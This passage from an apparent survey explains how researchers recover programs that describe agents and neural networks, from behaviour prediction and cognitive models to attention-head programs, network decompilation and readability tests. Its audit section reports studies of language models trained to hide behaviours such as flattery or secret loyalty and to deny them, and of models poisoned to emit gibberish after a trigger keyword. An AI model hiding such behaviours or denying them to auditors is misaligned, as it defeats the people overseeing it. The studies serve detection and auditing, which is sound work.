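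In the second test, ten people acted out the same ten behaviours in Construction from a description, without seeing the code. The third test used Partnr, a household simulator in which language-model agents do chores such as tidying toys. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", the agent would use at one step near the end of a run.

The table compares ROTE with AutoToM, an inverse-planning method in which a language model proposes goals and beliefs, and with asking a language model directly for the next action. Each figure is the method's best result with any of three small language models.

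| Agent observed | ROTE | Direct prompting | AutoToM | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs, several steps | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| People, several steps | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Language-model agents, one step | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

ROTE also had the advantage of four variants to choose from, but this advantage was small, since its plainest variant reached 47.9%, 30.5% and 53.7%. Jha and colleagues give behaviour cloning's results only in charts, but ROTE was significantly more accurate in all three tests, even though the cloning network for Construction had trained on hundreds of other runs by the scripted agents.

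AutoToM was a weak baseline. It scored zero with two of the three language models, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it returned no usable answers. ROTE has a similar weakness because it needs a language model that can code. In Partnr, two ROTE variants using a general-purpose DeepSeek model scored 2.6% and 11.4%, while direct prompting of the same model scored 33.3%.

ROTE got nearly half of the actions wrong even when the agent was a program that Python could express perfectly. With people it got only a third right, which is twice as good as guessing. Neither of the other language-model methods clearly beat guessing. But the people were following instructions to patrol or fetch, so there was a script to find. The experiment provides little evidence about people pursuing their own goals.

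The language-model agents are the best test of whether ROTE can model an agent that doesn't follow a script, and ROTE did well on them. The task was easy in one respect, because ROTE had to predict only which tool the agent would use, not the object it would use it on. Requiring the programs to be written as state machines lowered accuracy in Partnr from 53.7% to 44.0% with the coding model that Jha and colleagues used for their main results, but made little difference in Construction with the same model.

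Jha and colleagues also report that, on average, ROTE predicts people as accurately as other people do. They showed 25 volunteers recorded runs and asked them to predict the next five actions. The volunteers first saw three earlier runs by the same agent, while ROTE saw only the current one, so ROTE had no information advantage. ROTE was better on repetitive tasks such as moving up and down, but the volunteers were much better on clockwise patrols and on goals such as moving blocks to a corner. For the scripted agents, the evidence of parity is a test that found no significant difference (p = 0.17 over several steps), which is weaker than showing that the two are equal.

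ROTE could reuse the programs it had inferred on one map on a new map without rewriting or reweighting them. It predicted scripted agents less well there than on the original map, but still better than the alternatives did. Running a program is also much faster than querying a language model again at every step.

### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

A trace of 20 steps gives 20 chances to tell competing programs apart, but LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, work from a single answer. They study the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids linked by a hidden rule, and the solver has to draw the output for a new grid. They chose wrong answers because a correct answer reveals little about how someone reached it.

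For each wrong answer, their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the puzzle, the wrong answer and a correct program, written in a DSL with 160 functions.
2. It proposes 15 sets of edits to the correct program, five each with a limit of two, four and eight lines.
3. The method applies each set, deletes any code that no longer affects the output, and runs the result on the test grid.
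4. It keeps a program only if the output matches the wrong answer. On grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ, but a program must come as close as the best of the 15.

LeGris and colleagues first removed answers that probably didn't come from a mistaken rule, such as blanks, copies of a displayed grid and answers within two cells of being right. The method reproduced 49.1% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts by people. On the 400 puzzles with human-written solutions, it reproduced 52.5% of the attempts, compared with 25.8% for trying every possible one-line edit (more than 16 million).

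Two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, attempted the same 400 puzzles.

| Solver | Correct answers | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening | Wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 points | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9 points | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6 points | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3 points | 49.1% |
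| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3 points | 42.6% |

(For the language models, the last two columns cover only the 56 puzzles that every solver sometimes got wrong.)

"Wrong feature" is the share of reproduced errors that apply the right operation but base it on the wrong property. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

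"Extra shortening" is how much shorter these programs are than the correct one, minus the shortening that occurs when the method reproduces a correct answer. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and language models both oversimplify, and that weaker solvers do it more. The trend across solvers is clear, but the subtraction may not remove all of the method's bias. The method needs no real edit to reproduce a correct answer, because the correct program already gives it. To reproduce a wrong answer, it has to break something in the program, and broken programs tend to lose lines.

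People and language models also differed in which puzzles they found hard. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34. Programs for people's errors more often skipped a single drawing or colouring step (about 12%, against 2–9% for the language models), while programs for the language models' errors more often added arithmetic (10–16%, against 5% for people). A classifier given only the differences between each program and the correct one could tell people from language models better than chance, scoring 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It couldn't do so reliably for the two most accurate configurations.

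Reproducing a person's wrong answer is easier than predicting it, because the language model is given the answer before it writes the program. The method doesn't test the program on another answer by the same person. The worked examples in each puzzle provide a partial check, since a person who believed in a rule would presumably have noticed whether it fitted the examples. Only 22.6% of the reproduced human errors have programs that get at least one example right. For the rest, the person may have known a better rule and applied it badly, or the program may not be the rule the person used.

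### Evolving models of choice

For decades, psychologists have written programs that model human choices by hand, usually as a few equations for how rewards change preferences. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, using FunSearch, an evolutionary method like genetic programming except that a language model makes the changes to the programs. On data from three species learning which options are rewarded, the evolved programs predicted choices better than the best existing models.

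*Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) takes a simpler approach, with only ten rounds. In each round, a language model writes three candidate models as Python functions and then receives their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalizes each adjustable parameter. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human researchers would normally carry out.

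Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended the evolutionary method to five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys. Each program reads the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for every possible next choice. In most datasets, all subjects share one program, but its numerical settings, such as a learning rate, vary by subject. A program's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices the subjects actually made.

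The search first optimizes only for fit, then simplifies the best programs while keeping a set share of their advantage over the hand-made model. The programs evolved for fit alone beat the hand-made models on every dataset, by 5.8 percentage points for people and by 0.5 to 1.4 points for the animals. On average they matched recurrent neural networks. But they were nearly 13 times as complex as the hand-made models on a measure that estimates the effort of understanding code. The simplest versions scored about 40% lower than the hand-made models on that measure, and nearly all of the simplified programs still predicted choices better than the hand-made models.

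One result for people shows what such a program can add. The participants chose repeatedly among four keys that paid varying numbers of points. In the standard model, the value Q of the chosen key moves part of the way toward the latest reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

A reward received k choices of that key ago still counts with weight α(1−α)^k, so old rewards should encourage a person to stay with the key. The evolved programs amount to setting α to 1, so that the latest reward replaces the old value. The values of the other keys drift toward the recent average reward. An older reward then no longer raises the value of the key that produced it, but it raises the average and so makes the other keys more appealing. The programs therefore predict that the latest reward encourages staying and that earlier rewards encourage switching. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data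 and found it.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, applied the approach to language models. They took records of 411 people playing up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots, and had four language models play the same bots. They then evolved one program for people and one for each language model. All five programs predicted moves significantly better than a hand-made model from behavioural game theory. They predicted the moves of people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as a recurrent network did, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 better.

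For the comparison, Wang and colleagues chose the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best. All five programs learn the value of each move and keep a record of the opponent's habits. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each move. The Gemini programs count how often one move follows another, and the GPT 5.1 program looks back two moves. Gemini and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger record is the reason.

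That explanation is plausible, but the program for people can also exploit sequences in another way. Its table of values depends on what both players did in the previous round, so it can learn that scissors tends to win after a certain pair of moves without predicting the opponent's next move. The program also describes an average over hundreds of people. If some of them tracked one pattern and some another, a simple count could be the best summary of the group even if it described no individual player.

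### From prediction to explanation

Most of these researchers are cautious about what a good fit shows. Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses and don't claim to have found the true mechanism, and Kasenberg and colleagues say much the same. LeGris and colleagues say their method finds a rule the solver may have applied, but not how the solver arrived at it. Jha and colleagues go further, arguing that if a belief is just a disposition to act, then predicting an agent's internal states and the transitions between them is equivalent to inferring its beliefs. They also say that nobody has yet tested whether the structure of ROTE's programs matches how people reason about other minds.

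The objection, as with the minimax agents, is that a program can match an agent's moves without matching its method. Of the ten Construction agents, one follows the outer wall clockwise, and another plans a route from corner to corner that avoids coloured blocks. On a map with no blocks near the wall, both walk the same circuit, so a program for either would predict the other perfectly. No trace from that map could show which one has anything like an aversion to blocks. Putting a block in the way would settle it, but that would mean querying the agents rather than only observing them.

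ROTE's output can differ widely from the agent's actual method and tell a reader little about the agent. The sample program that Jha and colleagues print for Construction picks a legal move at random unless it has a block to interact with, although none of the ten agents wanders at random. In another printed example, the language model describes a patrolling agent's behaviour as "essentially random exploration".

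LeGris and colleagues measured the problem directly by generating 148 wrong answers from known programs, each of which was between one and three edits from a correct program. When allowed three edits, their method found a program that reproduced the answer in 99.3% of cases, but it found the program that had produced the answer in only about two-thirds. The test was favourable because the true program was always a few edits from a correct one and written in the language the method used, which no one can assume about a person.

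A program is more credible when it predicts a pattern that nobody had looked for, as the rule about old rewards did. That finding is good evidence that the pattern exists, and it counts against the standard model. It is weaker evidence for the overwriting mechanism, because the pattern was found in the same dataset used to produce the program, and other mechanisms could also explain it.

Predicting choices in a new task is a harder test. In *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity*, formulas fitted to one information-gathering task also predicted choices in a different one, better than a standard rule for balancing exploration against reward. The paper also compares its formulas with brain activity, which requires access to the agent's internals.

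Two systems from June 2026 run experiments, which observation alone can't replace. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that keeps a theory only if it survives experiments shown in simulation to distinguish it from its rivals. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes Auto-Psych, which designs experiments to distinguish between candidate programs and runs them with human participants. In tests with simulated participants, it recovered the programs that generated their behaviour, including some that don't resemble human psychology. With real people, the winning programs predicted behaviour much better than the programs researchers supplied at the start, though two of the winners were also much more complex.

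Language models would be easier subjects for such experiments, because an investigator can replay the same situation many times and change one detail. Wang and colleagues had the language models play the same bots that people had played, which made the comparison fair, but they didn't design new bots to distinguish between candidate programs.

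## Programs recovered by looking inside the network

Two of the scripted agents in the Construction experiments could walk the same circuit for different reasons, and a recording of that walk could not show which agent had made it. An investigator with access to a neural network's internals can also record its activations and write a program that reproduces them. Researchers have used activations to explain single components of language models and to turn very small networks into complete programs.

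### Programs for attention heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one (in some models, to later ones too). The weights add up to 1, and the head passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. For a text of n tokens, the weights form an n-by-n table called the attention pattern:

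A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K each hold a list of d numbers for every token. Multiplying them compares each list in Q with each list in K, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1 for each token.

Some patterns are easy to describe, such as "attend to the previous token". Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write the descriptions as Python functions that take a text and return a predicted pattern:

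1. Run the transformer on simple short stories and record the head's pattern on each.
2. List the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt, and have Claude Sonnet 4 write a function that reproduces the pattern.
3. Score the function against the real patterns.
4. Show Claude the texts on which the function did best and worst, with the real and predicted patterns, and ask for a revision.
5. Keep whichever version scores higher on texts held back for the purpose.

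This method applies the familiar loop of proposing and testing to one part of a network instead of a whole agent. It still matches only that part's inputs and outputs, so a function may, for instance, call a grammar parser, which the head cannot do.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), where Â is the predicted pattern:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â), summed over all pairs of tokens

Suppose that, for one token, the head puts 0.7 of its weight on the first token of the text, 0.2 on the previous token and 0.1 on the token itself. A function that puts all its weight on the first token scores 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, even though the head also puts 70% of its weight there.

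Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, at a cost of about $150. The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each attention head in BERT-base, GPT-2-small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, all small models by current standards.

The program written for a particular head often fitted it badly. The mean IoU was 0.46 for GPT-2 and only 0.28 for TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues then searched the library for the best program for each head, which raised the means to 0.61 and 0.67. The best program came from a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. (These figures are from the appendix. The main text gives higher means for the best programs: 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT's heads were harder to fit.)

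Much of the fit comes from picking the best of many programs, which works because many heads do nearly the same thing. A substantial share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token, so any program that does this will fit them fairly well. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform patterns, which are easy to beat. A single program that always attends to the first token would have been a harder baseline to beat.

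### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues also ran the transformers with programs replacing the real attention patterns, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. This tests whether a program's errors affect the rest of the network, and it requires access to the network's internals.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. But a wrong pattern may do more damage than none, so switching the same heads off is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, switching heads off did more harm than replacing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equal harm until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off.

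On six question-answering benchmarks, Hayes and colleagues could replace 30–40% of the heads with programs without a significant loss of accuracy. They conclude that the programs "almost completely capture the functional role" of that many heads. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Below those levels, accuracy can't show whether the programs are good substitutes, because the models answer about as well with the heads simply removed. The perplexity results are better evidence, at least for GPT-2 and Llama-3B.

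Even a perfect program for every head would leave most of the model unexplained. The programs specify which tokens a head draws on, but the original network still determines what information the head takes from them and what later layers do with it. The layers between the attention heads, which transform each token's numbers separately, have no programs.

### From a recurrent network to an adder

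Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turned whole networks into programs, but they trained the networks themselves. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), starts with a task and looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs it with 100% accuracy on a test batch. At each step i, the network computes

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i)

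where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output. MIPS tries to replace f and g with formulas.

One task is to add two ten-digit binary numbers. The network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right, and outputs the digits of the sum. The smallest network that MIPS found has a hidden state of two numbers, so each state is a point on a plane.

1. *Simplify the network.* Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, since anyone can rotate or stretch the plane and adjust the other weights to compensate. MIPS converts the network to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
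2. *Group the hidden states.* About 10,000 recorded states fall into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible values, so MIPS treats the hidden state as two bits.
3. *Label the clusters.* There are 24 ways to assign 00, 01, 10 and 11 to four clusters. MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.
4. *Fit the formulas.* With two bits of state and two of input, f is a table with 16 rows. MIPS looks for a short formula that gives each bit of the next state.

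With clearer variable names, the resulting program is:

```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for i in range(10):
        digits.append(carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i])
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
    return digits
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The recovered program is a ripple-carry adder, which adds numbers the way children learn to on paper, carrying a 1 to the next column when necessary. One hidden bit is the carry and the other is the latest digit of the sum, although the training data contained only the numbers and their sums.

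Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds ten-digit binary numbers correctly. There are only about a million pairs of such numbers, so a computer could also have tested them all. As with the racing program, the proof applies to the program and not to the network it came from.

When a task involves whole numbers instead of bits, the hidden states often form a grid, and MIPS has to find the grid's spacing. In one dimension, the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

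MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, so together they solved 43. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw a single input list with its output and had three attempts, while each network trained on at least 40 million sequences, counting repeats. But GPT-4 Turbo could draw on all the public code in its training data. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark can show only that MIPS solves some tasks a language model misses, not that it is better than a language model. They also left out tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the score measures only how often MIPS could extract a program from a network that already worked. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and a current model would presumably solve many more of the tasks.

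Small changes to a task could make MIPS fail. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in base 3. In tasks where the network must identify which digit has occurred most often, it stores a continuous quantity that doesn't fall into clusters. In other tasks, noise puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fits, although a person could guess the intended one from the table.

### Separating programs with the same outputs

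Hidden states can help distinguish between programs that give the same outputs. The adder, for example, could in principle keep a running total of both numbers and read each digit of the sum from that, and no query could distinguish this program from the carrying program. But ten-digit binary numbers have 2,047 possible sums, so a network that stored running totals would need far more than four clusters of hidden states. The adder has only four, which rules that program out. Hidden states can also speed up the search for differences that do affect the output, as they did in finding counterexamples for state machines.

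Real networks do sometimes solve the same task in different ways. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Xinting Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from ordinary small transformers. Their method translates a transformer into an equivalent program in RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and then removes the parts that hardly affect the output. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For copying strings in which no pair of neighboring tokens occurs twice, they found two quite different programs. One records which groups of three tokens occur together, and the other only selects and combines earlier tokens.

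Looking inside the network narrows the choice of program but doesn't always leave only one. The method accepts a program that gives the same answer as the network on 90% of inputs, and different settings can produce different programs, though Huang and colleagues found that these were often similar. Where a network could handle inputs longer than those it was trained on, the method succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for every network that couldn't handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that those networks contain no short program. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the method can also fail when a short program exists, so a failure on its own is hard to interpret. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

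### Networks that are easier to read

One way to avoid failed extractions is to build the network for extraction. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that stores its intermediate results as separate numbers. Each attention head learns to fetch one earlier value, and each arithmetic unit usually takes only two inputs, so a formula-fitting tool can work on one unit at a time. This method did about as well as MIPS on the tasks both can handle, and it can also extract programs that use continuous quantities. But it can't explain an agent already trained with an ordinary design.

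A language model can now read some networks directly from their weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. The models could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also found that the network has no connection to the bricks and that its moves depend only on the ball and paddle, which black-box tests could only have suggested.

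The task was unusually easy, however, because Astra had written the network's weights itself, without any training. It had in effect compiled a program into a network with only about 4% nonzero weights, whereas ordinary training makes nearly all of them nonzero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra identified from the weights where objects appeared on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, it wrongly described the agent as avoiding the action that hits the moles.

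### The argument over audits

Outsiders often can't use any of these methods because the developer won't give them access to the model's internals. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this seriously weakens independent audits of AI systems. As of early 2024, they knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had used more than queries and limited documentation.

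The central argument for access to the weights is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't show that there are none. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the output in a harmful direction, instead of searching by trial and error. Further training can also bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove.

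Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. Queries can produce examples of the chatbot not adapting. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, because the chatbot would then apparently have no information to adapt to. But the classifiers might be too weak to find that information, and Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect.

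Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets and weights. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work at the developer's site, as inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. Outputs are direct evidence of what a system does, while its code and training data provide less conclusive evidence. The same test works on systems of any design and still works after a developer retrains the system. Black-box access also costs less and exposes fewer secrets. But Cen and Alur accept that it isn't always sufficient, for example to judge whether a developer followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more access to ask for.

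The best reply in defence of behavioural methods is an experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then had ten guesses to identify each behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and they raised success to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that used activations did worse, and one that tried to steer the target toward honesty cut success to 22.3%.

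These results are good evidence that an auditor with limited time should start with better prompts. They aren't evidence against giving auditors the weights, since someone who has the weights can still send prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use evidence that a tool had found, and a more capable investigator might have used it. The task was to name a behaviour, and outputs are the most direct evidence of that. Access to internals might have helped more if auditors had been asked to work out how a model produces the behaviour, or to find a rare trigger.

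So far, though, access to the weights hasn't been enough to find such triggers. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to write gibberish after a particular keyword, then gave Astra the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as plain text. Astra couldn't run code. It identified the poisoned model in all ten runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training, but in only seven of ten when the poisoning came at the end, which is compatible with guessing. It never found the keyword or described what the keyword did.

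Test models with planted behaviours may also give a misleading picture of which tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 such models and found that the training often damaged their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into words, showed the planted behaviour less clearly in models that had kept less general knowledge (correlation 0.76). An experiment on badly damaged models could therefore make the logit lens look less useful than it would be on a model that people use.

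## Whether the recovered programs can be read

Every method so far produces source code or something close to it, and many researchers call the result interpretable for that reason alone. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observe that researchers usually print a few programs and claim that people can understand them. They also point out that a neural network counts as a program in any language that has layers and units. Layout can also make a program hard to read, as in the single-file programs that language models wrote for ProgramBench.

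Simulatability is how easily a person can work out what a program will do. In a 2018 essay, Zachary Lipton distinguished the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole program. For example, a balanced decision tree with 63 tests uses only six of them to choose an action, but a person has to read all 63 to know the whole policy.

### Measuring readability without readers

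Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used two measurements as proxies. They used the time a program takes to choose one action to represent a reader's effort in working out that action, and the program's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it.

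They took neural networks that other people had trained and fitted simpler policies to imitate them, using plain imitation, DAgger and VIPER's weighted version of DAgger. The simpler policies were of four kinds:

- linear policies, which give each action a weighted sum of the inputs as its score
- decision trees, which test one input at a time
- oblique trees, whose tests can combine inputs
- very small neural networks

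This produced about 40,000 policies for 16 environments: eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. About 35,000 of the policies were for the control problems and only 400 were for Atari.

Running time and size depend on how someone has written the code, and a software library can hide any policy behind a single call. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that carries out one operation after another. For Mountain Car, the task of getting out of a valley, the core of one linear policy looks like this, with the numbers rounded and the variables renamed:

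```
push_left  =  0.97 * position - 30.83 * velocity + 0.58
do_nothing = -0.21 * position + 22.59 * velocity - 0.63
push_right = -0.76 * position +  8.24 * velocity + 0.05
```

Each line computes the score of one action, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. At position −0.5 and velocity 0.05, the scores are −1.45, 0.60 and 0.84, so the policy pushes right. At the same position with velocity −0.05, the scores are 1.64, −1.65 and 0.02, so it pushes left. In both cases it pushes the car the way it is already moving, which is a sensible way to build up speed. The code is only three lines long, but a reader has to do arithmetic to see that it behaves this way.

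Without unfolding, policies of the same kind had nearly the same measurements regardless of size. With unfolding, the ranking depended on the measure, because trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

No kind of policy was best in every environment. A small neural network gave the best balance of reward and readability on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did on Pong. On Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, no policy reached the score that counted as solving it. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable an environment's good policies were, especially when Kohler and colleagues measured readability by running time.

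On LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, Kohler and colleagues' result shows which small policies learned the game well by imitation. Their conclusion that a policy needs a minimum level of interpretability to solve Pong is too strong, because they set the passing score no higher than that of a large network that already played the game.

The evidence that the two measurements track human understanding is indirect. Kohler and colleagues didn't test any readers, but compared their rankings with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. They also found that networks with better scores took less time to verify formally, although a verification tool can handle much more arithmetic than a person can.

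Neither measurement improves when a program has good names. Changing *ball_height* to *x7* throughout a program leaves its running time about the same and makes the file smaller, so the program becomes more readable by the size measure. Unfolding also removes loops. The adder that Michaud and colleagues recovered from a recurrent network has two lines inside a loop that runs ten times, and unfolding would turn them into twenty lines. Kohler and colleagues leave programs with loops of varying length for later work, so their method suits formulas and trees better than richer programs.

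### Programs that experts can edit

An earlier project by several of the same researchers aimed to produce code that people could edit as well as read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which fits decision trees to a trained network and turns the best one into Python *if* statements. Each test can use one input or the difference between two, such as the player's height minus the ball's. INTERPRETER also drops inputs that never change and merges redundant branches. Extraction takes a few minutes. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the networks they were extracted from on six of eight Atari games, but they failed to control two simulated walking and hopping robots.

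The best-known problem with Seaquest is its reward. The game's manual tells players to rescue divers, but the agent earned its reward by shooting enemies, and neither the network nor the extracted program brought divers to the surface. The researchers added two lines at the top of the program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before the edit. This large effect from a small change is only weak evidence that the program is readable, because the new rule overrides everything below it. Its author didn't need to understand the other lines, and the same rule would work in front of the original network.

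One edit to the Pong program did depend on reading it. One of the program's six conditions used the height of the enemy's paddle where one would expect the height of the ball. The two are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the mistake rarely matters, but it lowers performance in a modified game where the enemy stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced *Enemy.y* with *Ball.y*, which prevented the drop and made no difference in the normal game. They knew what to look for because earlier work had found that Pong agents could rely on the enemy's position. The program alone couldn't have shown that the network had this fault, because with such a high correlation the tree-fitting step could have picked the enemy's height even if the network used the ball's.

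INTERPRETER also copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, choosing the same action every time, but the recovered program is harder to read than the original. The expert simply applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program begins by subtracting the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen and checking whether the result is below −17.5. This difference has no obvious meaning. Kohler and colleagues argue that such differences remain easy to understand because they often represent a distance, which is true of two heights on a screen but not of nitrogen and days.

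In the only human study of INTERPRETER, nineteen machine-learning practitioners looked at four kinds of Pong policy and rated each from 0 to 10 on qualities such as interpretability, trust and ease of correction. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings. But the researchers told participants that they did "not have to carefully read" the policies, and didn't require them to predict a move or fix a bug. The researchers made all the edits themselves.

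### Language models as readers

Bashir and colleagues test readability by asking a language model to explain a program and seeing whether the explanation is good enough to rebuild it:

1. GPT-4 reads the program and explains it in ordinary language, without jargon or line-by-line instructions.
2. A second copy checks that the explanation doesn't use programming terms.
3. A third copy writes a program from the explanation alone. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
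4. The score is how closely the rebuilt program's behavior matches the original's.

Ten ordinary C programs for tasks such as sorting and finding primes all scored 1, while ten programs for the same tasks, taken from a contest for deliberately unreadable code, all scored 0.

The main test used 20 synthesized programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each original, and to 73.2% when they added 23. Because the programs resembled one another, picking a different one from the set at random gave 73.3% agreement, so by this measure the explanations were worthless with 23 extra lines. For ten programs written by people, agreement fell less, from 98% to 85%.

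GPT-4's best programs reproduced 84% of the originals' wins, draws and losses when it received the explanations, and only 42% when it received a description of the game map instead. But Bashir and colleagues didn't check the scores against human readers, and they acknowledge that a language model may know much more about strategy games than the people a program is meant to teach. Newer models may also ignore useless lines that would still slow a person down, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to read.

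A more direct test would be to have a language model predict an agent's actions with and without seeing its program. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a problem with this kind of test for text classifiers. They asked language models to predict a classifier's answers on a set of texts, half of which the classifier had got wrong. A model that always gave the text's true class would therefore score 50%. Given only the task description and the names of the classes, the models scored above 70% on several datasets, and explanations added little.

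When the class names were hidden, an "explanation" that only revealed them beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. The same could happen with agents, since a language model could predict a Pong player's moves fairly well just by predicting good moves. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong, which for an agent would mean more situations in which it does something odd.

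### People as readers

The most direct test with people used a simulated self-driving car. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) recruited 231 people online. Each person watched four short clips of the car on a highway, predicted what it would do next and rated their confidence. They then answered the same questions with an explanation of the car's policy, given to each group as either a decision tree, *if-else* code, text generated from the tree or a simplified version of that text. All four formats came from the same tree.

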